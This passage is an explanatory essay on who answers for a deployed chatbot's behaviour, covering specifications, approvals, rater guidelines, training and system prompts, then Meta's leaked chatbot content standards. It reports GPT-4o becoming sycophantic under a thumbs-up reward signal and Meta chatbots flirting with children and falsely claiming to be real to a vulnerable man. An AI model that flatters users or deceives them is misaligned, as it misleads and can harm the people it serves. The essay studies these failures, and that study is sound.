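# Who answers for an AI model's behavior: policy authors, approvers, contractors and product teams

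## Who shapes what a deployed model does

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI deploy large language models, which are programs that produce text, to the public as chatbots and as components of other firms' software. Many people share in deciding how a deployed model answers. Some employees write rules for its conduct, and lawyers and executives approve them. Paid workers, usually employed by contractors, judge sample answers. Engineers use those judgments to train the model, product teams add instructions, and somebody decides that the model is ready for release. When the model gives a harmful or foolish response, it is not obvious which of these people should answer for it, or whether any will.

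The rule "do not flatter the user" shows how the work is divided. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model praises or agrees with people because they like it, whether or not the response is deserved. For example, if someone pastes the dull first chapter of a novel into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready for literary agents, a sycophantic model calls the chapter gripping.

### From the rule to the answer

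The rule usually begins in a behavior specification, a document stating how a model should act, which some companies publish and others keep internal. OpenAI publishes its specification as the Model Spec, and the newest version is dated October 29, 2026. Under that version, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

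Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and any employee may comment or propose a change, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The writers choose the wording and the examples, and they decide how much weight a rule carries. For example, OpenAI treats avoiding sycophancy as a default, which users and developers (the customers who build applications on the model) can change, rather than a hard rule that nobody outside the company can override. The writers also decide what happens when two rules conflict. OpenAI wants its model to be both warm and honest, so the model may be polite but should not tell white lies.

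The writers do not control how engineers produce the behavior. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It also describes much of the writing as translation, in which the drafters put existing safety and policy work into simpler, more consistent words. The person who wrote a sentence may therefore not have made the decision behind it.

Before a rule takes effect, it passes through an approval chain, the sequence of people or departments that must agree to it. Lawyers typically look for exposure to lawsuits and regulators, and policy staff look for conflicts with the company's other commitments. Either group can soften a rule, add an exception or delay it. At OpenAI, "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves final updates, with input from departments including legal, policy, communications and global affairs. The company does not name the people involved or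 explain whose objection is enough to stop a change. Reviewers at this stage mostly see the text of a rule, so a lawyer who approves "do not flatter the user" cannot tell from the wording how the model will respond to a user who shares a dull first chapter.

Next, somebody has to turn the rule into guidelines that tell raters, the people paid to compare, score or rewrite model answers, which answers to prefer. Company staff usually write these guidelines, and a contractor may add its own training material. The guidelines need far more detail than the rule. For example, someone must decide whether "a promising start" is flattery if the start is not promising, and whether an answer that opens with praise and then lists five faults is better than one that only lists the faults. Whoever decides such points is making policy, often in details that the approvers never saw. Raters can change only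 the scores they give. They typically see the guidelines and a pair of answers, but not the reasoning behind the rule or the finished model.

Engineers then convert the ratings into a training signal and combine it with others, such as automated graders and the reactions of ordinary users. They choose the mix, which determines how much honesty counts relative to, say, user satisfaction. They can see more of the process than almost anyone else, though mostly as aggregate scores. The mix can produce behavior that the written rules discourage. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, recounts how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy at the time. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people give a thumbs-up to responses that praise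 them.

After training, a model's behavior also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's messages. Product teams usually write it, and one line from them, such as "be encouraging", can conflict with a rule that took months to agree on. OpenAI's customers can add standing instructions too. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own system messages above a developer's instructions, which rank above the user's. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Because the rule against flattery is a default, a firm that sells a writing-coach app can ask the model for enthusiasm, and a novelist who uses the app may never learn of the request.

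Developers may not know that OpenAI's system messages exist, let alone what they contain, and users may not know about either these messages or the developers' own instructions, as OpenAI acknowledged in the same document. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Ian Brown (2023) argues that firms in the developers' position need their suppliers to explain how they built the system and to provide a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them.

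A launch gate is a test or review that a model must pass before release. Research and safety teams run the tests, and managers use the results to decide whether to block the model, send it back or accept a known fault. The managers see scores only for behavior that somebody thought to measure, so a model that flatters users can pass if nobody wrote a test for flattery.

Once the model is public, other staff monitor it through complaints, usage figures and samples of conversations. They are often the first to see how it answers actual novelists. They can ask for a new system prompt, a return to the previous model or more training, and what they learn may lead the writers to revisit the specification. But when the model calls a novelist's work "gripping", staff can't tell from the answer alone which earlier step led it to use that word.

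### Two routes into the model

For all these layers, a company has only two ways of getting a rule into a model.

The first is training, which adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model, a little at a time, until the model's answers score better. No line in the trained model corresponds to a rule such as "do not flatter the user", so nobody can read the rule there or check that it went in as intended. Training is also slow. OpenAI tries to write its Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead, and gives the lag in training as one reason its models depart from the text.

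The second route is the system prompt, which is written in ordinary prose. A product manager can read it in a few minutes and change it in an afternoon, and the change applies to new conversations at once. It affects only the product that uses it, so it is useful for varying the model's rules. OpenAI gives the user's age and the product the model appears in as reasons to vary them.

A model follows its system prompt only to the extent that training has taught it to. A prompt that forbids flattery, for example, may do little to stop a model whose training rewarded it. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the work inside those boundaries.

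It can be much easier to trace who decided what when a model's behavior is changed through a prompt than through training. A prompt edit can leave a record with a name, a time and the exact words. A training run leaves records of the data, code and settings that engineers used, but these do not show which of them produced the novelist's answer. Still, only people with access to a system prompt can read it. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but a user who cannot see those messages has no direct way to check.

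### Why a bad answer is hard to trace

When an ordinary program adds up an invoice wrongly, an engineer can usually reproduce the error, trace it to a line of code and look up who last changed that line. Even then, developers may not accept responsibility for the mistake. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits a complaint that co-author Helen Nissenbaum first made in 1996, that developers avoid responsibility by treating bugs as inevitable.

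A written rule does not fully determine a model's behavior, so a model may flatter a novelist for several reasons. Whoever wrote the rule may have given warmth too much weight. The rule may have been fine, but the rater guidelines applied it badly by rewarding encouragement for beginners. The guidelines may have been fine too, but the training mix outweighed them. Or the model may have been honest until a writing-coach company asked it to be upbeat. The novelist would see the same sentence in each case, and several of these explanations can be true at once.

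OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it cannot cover every situation that users will bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave incorrectly in a new situation. All of these can happen without anyone disobeying an instruction, which makes it harder to find someone to blame.

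OpenAI has measured how often its models follow the Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts, with help from AI models, covering 225 separate points in the Spec. A grading model read each answer alongside the Spec and scored it from 1 to 7. It repeated this five times, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking, the best model tested, complied 89% of the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously because the prompts are simple and aren't weighted by importance or by how often such questions come up. Newer models have appeared since, but in October 2026 OpenAI still acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

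Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec alone should, in theory, be enough to grade an answer, but in practice the grader did better with a short note for each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case. If a capable model needs help to work out what a rule requires, even with the full Spec, then many decisions about what the rule requires are made in the notes, guidelines and examples, which the people who approved the rule may not have read.

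An engineer with full access can still often trace an answer to a layer by asking the model the novelist's question again without the system prompt, trying the previous version of the model, or reading what raters said about similar answers. Tracing it from the layer to a person requires a decision record, a dated note of what was decided, by whom, on what grounds and over which objections. People outside the company usually have neither the access nor the record.

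### Contribution, blame, liability and accountability

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish several senses of "responsible". A person may have helped cause an outcome, may have had duties that came with a role, may be liable to a legal penalty, or may deserve moral criticism. On what the paper describes as the standard view, which it adopts, an AI system can be a cause but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so naming the model as the cause never fully answers the question of who is responsible.

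Causal contribution is the easiest of these to establish, but it does the least to settle who should answer for the outcome. Porter and colleagues recommend a test that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model becomes sycophantic once 60 out of 100 raters prefer flattering answers, and that 80 of them do. No single rater made the difference, since the other 79 would have been enough. But each of the 80 belongs to some group of exactly 60 that would have been just large enough, and each member was necessary to that group. Each rater is therefore a cause, as are the person who wrote the guidelines, the engineer who set the mix and the manager who approved the launch. Counting so many people as causes is one form of what scholars call the problem of many hands, the difficulty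 of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

Cooper and colleagues use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of moral blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault in doing so. A rater who carefully followed bad guidelines helped cause the flattery but is hardly at fault. Legal liability is a separate matter because it depends on what a court or statute attaches to the conduct, and it can fall on a company as well as a person. Porter and colleagues warn that people who infer blame from cause tend to end up with a scapegoat, typically whoever was closest to the harm.

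Accountability differs from all of these because it describes a relationship. The standard account comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not follow, but they must be possible, because otherwise, in Bovens's view, the actor is only providing information.

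This definition is narrower than everyday usage, and it excludes much that companies call accountability. Publishing a rulebook is a form of transparency, which gives a forum information to work with but obliges nobody to answer questions about it. OpenAI has also invited the public to say where they disagree with the new Spec. Bovens would class that as consultation, because it informs future decisions but doesn't require anyone to answer for past ones.

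Accountability can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues say that any accountability arrangement must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They note that someone may be the right person to answer because of their position in the hierarchy or their ability to explain what happened. A chief executive can be accountable for the rater guidelines without ever having seen them, while the engineer whose choice did most to produce the flattery may answer to nobody outside the team.

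When a model behaves badly, we can therefore ask whether anyone can trace the conduct to a decision and the people who made it, and separately whether anyone bears consequences for it. Either can happen without the other. A company may know who approved a rule and do nothing about it, or it may dismiss a contractor within the week without ever finding out where the fault lay.

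## What research on organizations says about shared responsibility

Long before companies released chatbots, scholars studied organizations in which many people contribute to a result and nobody seems to answer for it. Most of their examples come from government, space flight and nuclear power, so some lessons fit AI companies better than others.

### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is the classic statement of the problem of shared responsibility. People usually respond to the problem by holding either the person at the top or the whole organization responsible. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge individuals by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted freely.

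When a leader "takes responsibility" for a failure, the search for whoever made the mistakes can end early. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes this familiar ritual, in which the leader suffers few consequences.

We can judge individuals if we describe the outcome narrowly enough. In 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. No one person caused all of that damage, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that a key piece of safety equipment might fail, and they can answer for that. In the same way, whoever decided that raters should reward an answer for opening with a compliment can answer for that decision, even if nobody at the AI company caused "sycophancy" as a whole.

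Thompson is also strict about ignorance as an excuse. Executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake even if they did not foresee that exact mistake, because some kinds of mistake are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. But he concedes that even after we use his method to give everyone their fair share of blame for a disaster, the shares may add up to much less than the harm.

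In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of shared responsibility to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues later restated all four for machine learning.

The first barrier they discuss is the problem of many hands. In 1996, this meant that separate groups of engineers wrote parts of a program that also relied on other companies' software and hardware. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, select among trained models and monitor the result. Developers also often start from a model that another company trained, so one large group's work becomes a single component of another's.

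Another of the four excuses, that bugs are inevitable, is more plausible for machine learning than for ordinary software. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy in tests. Its developers can call any single misdiagnosis expected, since they never promised 100%. If accuracy drops after release, they can also blame a bug, even if they were negligent.

People may also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a part but had no intentions. Calling a system "intelligent" makes this mistake easier to make. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which a company owns and profits from software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service.

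Many more organizations are now involved. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the relationships of 36 model developers and found about 9,700 organizations. These include investors, regulators and competitors, so most had nothing to do with any particular chatbot answer, but the total gives some idea of how hard it is for an outsider to find who was responsible. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) list dispersed responsibility as one way AI supply chains cause harm. They add that companies often feed one AI system's outputs into another, and that because different inputs can produce the same output, nobody can reliably trace a result back to its source.

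Some responsibilities can also go unmet within a single company. Engineers may think their job is to make a safe, working product and expect managers or liability officers to consider its wider effects. Managers may think theirs is to produce good products and revenue. The ethicists hired to worry about everything else may be outside advisers "without real say", as Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) put it in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*. Everyone can then do their job as they understand it, while work that nobody considers their own goes undone. Schiff and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why companies fail to live up to their AI principles, but they do not measure how often it happens.

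### How reviewers come to approve a known fault

When many people share responsibility, it is hard to assign blame after a failure. Sharing responsibility can also help cause the failure, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F that morning. Thiokol managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but the original records showed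 that NASA had a clear procedure for making such decisions and had consistently followed it.

Vaughan's explanation begins with what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a warning. *System Effects* describes how this happened with the O-rings. Engineers had found erosion on earlier flights, but the next flight often had less damage or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. They attributed unusually bad damage to circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. When erosion became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The decisions to fly made sense to the people who made them, and became easier with each safe return.

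NASA's Flight Readiness Review should have interrupted this. It had four tiers, was open to all, and encouraged participants to challenge one another. But the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their engineering information. When a team concluded that the erosion was acceptable, the next tier based its own assessment on that team's evidence and conclusions, so the review ratified the original judgment without testing it.

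Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The organization's structure kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, although no individual was concealing anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. The internal safety staff might have challenged the teams' view of it, but they depended on NASA for money and authority and could not run tests of their own.

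NASA's experience after Challenger suggests that adding signatures doesn't solve the problem. The agency transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early. It included engineers at every level of review and had astronauts sign the final authorization to launch. It did not make the safety offices fully independent, and their funding still came from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and seven more people died. NASA had known about foam strikes for years and had come to accept them too.

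Vaughan's evidence shows how four reviews can contain only one real judgment, but it comes from two accidents at one agency, so we cannot use it to estimate how often layered review fails. If the team that built an AI model also chose its tests, a manager who approves the model from a page of test scores is in a similar position to NASA's senior reviewers.

### Blame for the nearest person

When nobody can work out who was responsible, somebody may get the blame anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

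One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but other people had designed the control room, and plant managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged pipes because they did not want to shut down the reactor.

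The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how the rules for approving a machine can determine in advance who is blamed for an accident. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled a plane that they could have saved. Pilots of such aircraft mostly monitor the computer, which prepares them poorly to take over from it suddenly. But under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover itself goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

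Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, or that they always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish suggests that misplaced blame is more likely right after a highly publicized accident, but the public learned of these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish picked a handful of cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced.

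Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, describe the same danger for AI systems in medicine and transport, where the operator may become a "liability sink", held responsible for outputs that resulted from someone else's choices. A chatbot has no such operator, and the nearest equivalent may be the employee who last edited the system prompt. Prompt edits are easier to trace than training choices, so an investigation that relies on the clearest records will tend to lead to that employee, whether or not the prompt was the main problem.

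### Do people do less when others could act?

The claim that people behave less responsibly in groups is different from the claim that responsibility is hard to assign in a group. Psychologists have tested the first claim, mostly by staging emergencies.

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student in a separate room to discuss the strains of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One belonged to a young man who mentioned he was prone to seizures and later appeared to have one, choking and begging for help. Some students believed they alone could hear him, while others believed one or four more people were listening. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the students could not tell what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room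 and get help.

The victim's voice cut off about two minutes after the seizure began. By then, 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. After six minutes, when the experiment ended, everyone in the first group had gone for help, but 38% of those in the largest group had not.

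Darley and Latané suggest that people in a group share both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and that each can suppose somebody else has already acted. The students who didn't help seemed to care, since many had trembling hands and asked anxiously whether the victim was all right. They also said that the presence of other people hadn't affected them, although the results showed that it had. A company that asks its reviewers whether they feel less responsible in a large approval chain may therefore get sincere but useless answers.

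But the victim cares whether *anyone* helps, and a larger group has more potential helpers. Darley and Latané give the formula. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the rest, then the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Putting their own percentages into it gives a surprising result:

- One listener: 85%.
- Two listeners: 1 − 0.38², or about 86%.
- Five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

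By the time his voice cut off, the victim was about as likely to have got help from a group of five listeners as from one listener alone, but the help came later with five. At 45 seconds, a lone listener would have gone for help about half the time, and no one in a group of five would have. Diffusion of responsibility was strong in this experiment, but only just strong enough to cancel the advantage of having more listeners.

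The experiment was small, with only 13 students tested in the smallest group size and 13 in the largest. But *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a review of later research, describes "a great number of studies" that support the basic finding that an individual is less likely to help when others are present.

The effect seems to depend on how serious the situation looks. Fischer led an earlier experiment in which participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who sat with another person, The Psychologist reported. When he was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%. If reviewers behave the same way, an approval chain will be worse at stopping a chatbot that is mildly flattering than a chatbot that gives out instructions for poison.

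It is far from certain that these findings apply to AI companies, because the participants in these studies were bystanders whom nobody had asked to look out for emergencies. A lawyer or safety tester at an AI company is employed to look out for problems, knows the colleagues involved, and can usually talk to them. But colleagues also have reasons to keep quiet that strangers lack, such as wanting to stay on good terms with the person whose launch they would delay.

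### The arithmetic of an approval chain

Suppose a flaw in new rater guidelines will reach the model unless a reviewer stops it. Two simple calculations lead to opposite conclusions about whether more reviewers would help.

In the optimistic case, each reviewer catches half of all errors, independently of the others. Four reviewers together then miss 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of errors.

The other calculation uses the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced. Here every reviewer has noticed the flaw, and one objection is enough to fix it. Each reviewer gains 1 if anybody objects, but whoever objects loses 0.2, perhaps through extra work or an irritated boss. They all decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

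A reviewer who objects always gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A reviewer who stays silent gets 1 if any of the other n − 1 reviewers objects, and 0 otherwise. If each reviewer stays silent with probability q, silence is worth 1 − q^(n−1) on average. If all the reviewers were certain to object, or all were certain to stay silent, each would do better by switching. When they all behave alike, the equilibrium is therefore where objecting and staying silent are worth the same on average, so q^(n−1) = 0.2. The probability that all n reviewers stay silent is q^n, or 0.2^(n/(n−1)).

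| Number of reviewers | Chance that nobody catches an error | Chance that nobody objects to a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

The middle column assumes that reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose instead that half of all errors are obvious, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are subtle, so that each catches only 10%. Each reviewer still catches half of all errors on average, but four reviewers now miss about 33% of them, because a subtle error that gets past one will probably get past the rest. If all four rely on the same faulty summary, as NASA's senior reviewers in effect did, they may do no better than one. It helps to choose reviewers who know different things, such as a lawyer and an engineer, because two lawyers may overlook the same errors.

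Reviewers may also try less hard when they know others will check after them, but their effort would have to drop a lot to cancel the benefit of having more reviewers. If a single reviewer catches half of all errors, four independent reviewers do worse only if each catches less than about 16%.

The right-hand column depends on something else, which is that every reviewer reasons about the others and holds back accordingly. With two reviewers, each objects 80% of the time. With ten, each objects only 16% of the time, a drop so steep that it more than cancels the extra numbers. I find it hard to believe that real people adjust so finely, and

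 the result changes completely if they don't. If each of the ten objected 30% of the time, out of conscience or stubbornness, the chance that nobody objected would fall from 17% to under 3%, which is lower than for two reviewers. The game gives a reason to worry about large groups, but it doesn't establish that they are quieter.

It also points to a simple remedy. If the company tells one reviewer that this flaw is theirs to raise and that nobody else will, that reviewer gets 0.8 by objecting and nothing by staying silent, so they object. The other nine can stay and contribute what they know. This works only if the reviewer gains more than they lose by objecting. If an objection could damage their career, even a reviewer who is solely responsible may keep quiet.

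### Can the company itself be responsible?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group such as a company can itself be responsible. According to Braham and van Hees in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Pettit also describes a "problem of no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for an outcome although none of its members is.

Suppose three managers will release a model if it is honest, safe and reliable, and they settle each point by majority vote. Ana doubts that it is honest, Ben that it is safe, and Carla that it is reliable, but each is satisfied on the other two points. The model therefore passes every vote two to one, and the company releases it, even though all three managers privately think it should wait. The decision belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to Ana, Ben or Carla.

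Braham and van Hees think that conclusions of this kind are "too quick", and the example partly supports them. Any of the three could have said, "I would not release this," or asked why they were voting point by point. Whoever chose the voting procedure also bears some responsibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a dispute over whether it is fair to hold groups responsible. Blaming a group may be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm, but refusing to blame it may leave nobody with a reason to prevent further harm. Thompson accepts that we can hold organizations responsible and sometimes should punish them. He objects to holding *only* the organization responsible, because then either every member is equally to blame or every member is excused. Even if we hold a company responsible, some person still has to rewrite its rater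 guidelines.

This is why Thompson wants investigators to name individuals even when they do not want to punish anyone. He criticizes the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for declining to do so. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and reported that "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell whose job to redesign.

Vaughan's account of NASA is compatible with this position, even though the agency removed individual managers and then repeated the disaster. An investigator has to know who decided what, and on what information, to find out that senior reviewers were relying on the project teams' conclusions. The mistake is to stop there and replace the people, leaving their successors with the same information and pressures.

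Thompson admits that his remedy adds more hands. He would appoint overseers whose only job is to find defects in how the organization works and get them fixed, so that we know whom to blame if the overseers fail. They would need to be independent. Before the Gulf oil spill, one government agency both encouraged and regulated drilling, and Thompson thinks encouraging drilling would probably have taken priority even if the agency had not also been corrupt. He also warns against adding layers of overseers with the same duties, which would recreate the original problem and raise the question of who oversees the last of them.

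Ryan and colleagues propose a more modest step: writing down who is responsible for which task before anything goes wrong, then looking for tasks that two people both think are theirs and tasks that belong to nobody. They concede that no one could record every decision behind an AI system. But a company can discover from a partial record that five departments approve its rater guidelines and none is responsible for reading the examples.

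## Meta's chatbot rules and the people who approved them

Something like this may have happened at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It covered the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on the company's platforms, and its drafters had classed romantic conversation with children as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Dawn was one of the outlets that carried the Reuters story, under the title *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

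Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so outsiders know what the rules were and which departments approved them. But it is still unclear who was responsible for the passages on children.

### What the standards were for

Staff and contractors used the standards to decide which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who broke the story, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that the contractors included people who train the models, so the document served at least partly as rater guidelines.

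The drafters warned that "acceptable" answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. Horwitz described them as answers that might be a little unfortunate, but not bad enough for anyone to tinker with the model.

The difference matters in training. Suppose a model calls a dull first chapter "gripping". If the guidelines describe the ideal answer, a rater will mark this one down, and the model will gradually become more honest. If the guidelines list "gripping" as acceptable, the rater will let it pass, and the model will keep any habit of flattery it already had, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

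Listing acceptable answers rather than ideal ones probably affects approval too. A lawyer reviewing the list has to decide only whether the company can tolerate each answer, not whether it wants its chatbot to talk that way. It must be easy to keep saying yes over 200 pages of strange cases.

The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to comment on how attractive the child was. One worked example applied this to an eight-year-old. However, the standards prohibited a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

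Other rules banned something and then made an exception. Meta AI could not use hate speech, but it could write statements that demean people for characteristics such as race. The rules allowed, for example, a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta AI could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend", but it could produce false material if it admitted that the material was untrue. With a disclaimer, it could write an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection.

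Meta's products carry a warning that the information they give may be wrong, but a disclaimer may not help the person reading it much. On the same day, Horwitz reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey who had lost some mental function after a stroke. A Meta chatbot had flirted with him, told him it was real and given him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. Horwitz told Hendrix that flirting was "fully acceptable and fully baked in" to Meta's digital companions.

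The drafters also had to decide in detail which images Meta AI could produce, and some of their rules are odd. If a user asked for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless, covering herself with her hands, Meta AI could refuse by showing her holding an enormous fish instead. If a user asked for "kids fighting", it could show a boy punching a girl, but not one small girl impaling another.

Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She also pointed out that producing troubling content is different from letting a user post it. Meta can at least say that someone else wrote a user's post.

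### How an error collects several approvals

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations, and that its policies prohibit content that sexualizes children as well as sexualized role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced these policies inconsistently. Engadget recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* that a Meta representative had given it a slightly different account, describing the passages as hypotheticals rather than actual policy.

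Stone may well be right that the passages contradicted other Meta rules. Horwitz was fairly confident that a human user who spoke to a child in this way on one of Meta's platforms would be breaking them. But that only makes the approvals harder to understand. The staff of three departments, and a chief ethicist, had agreed to something that the company now considers plainly wrong, and Stone did not explain how. There are at least four possibilities:

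- **They read the passages and agreed with them.** In that case the passages were Meta's policy in any ordinary sense, and the company later changed its mind.
- **They never read the passages.** They may have approved a summary, or the general principles, or only the sections that concerned their own department.
- **Somebody added the passages later.** The list of approvers would then describe an earlier version of the document.
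- **Somebody noticed and it made no difference.** A reviewer may have assumed that a colleague would object, or may have objected and lost.

It is much less likely that the reviewers read carefully and all missed the passages. If four independent reviewers each had a 90% chance of noticing the problem, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. Shared blind spots would make that more likely, but the passages were easy to recognize as wrong.

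Different people are also at fault in each case. If somebody added the passages after approval, that person is at fault, and so is whoever let people edit an approved document. If the approvers signed without reading, they are at fault, and Thompson would not accept their ignorance as an excuse. The manager who asked them to approve 200 pages is also at fault.

The drafters stated a general rule, set an age threshold and explained why the sample answer was acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with the word "erroneous", which suggests a slip. Horwitz called the result "crystal clear" and said it was an "operational document" that Meta was using to train its model, rather than loose thoughts about what the guidelines should be.

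That weakens the claim that the passages were only hypotheticals. The drafters did make up the child and the conversation, but people who judge answers learn a policy largely from its examples. If an example permits something the general policy forbids, a contractor with a queue of answers to get through will probably follow the example.

Meta also had reasons to reread the document before Reuters contacted it. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots could have sexual conversations with minors. In May, many state attorneys general wrote to the company about its celebrity chatbots exposing children to sexualized content, according to a later letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). Yet Meta removed the passages only in August, after Reuters had sent its questions. Perhaps nobody at Meta connected the complaints with the rules because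 the people who approved the rules hadn't heard about the complaints.

Stone said Meta was still revising the document but had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta had no comment on the examples about race and the British royal, and it declined to provide the new version. This complicates the explanation that the passages on children were an error. The same people approved the whole document, so if they failed to catch those passages, their approval is weak evidence that the others were not mistakes. An outsider cannot tell whether Meta regarded the passage on race as another mistake or as its policy.

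According to Horwitz, Meta said that senior people in policy and elsewhere never really intended to authorize the passages on children. That may be true, but if so, a person at Meta can approve a rule without intending it, and a list of approvers is weak evidence of what anyone decided. The attorneys general ignored this distinction. They wrote of "the company's approval" and left Meta to work out what each person had intended.

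### What Meta's staff wrote in early 2024

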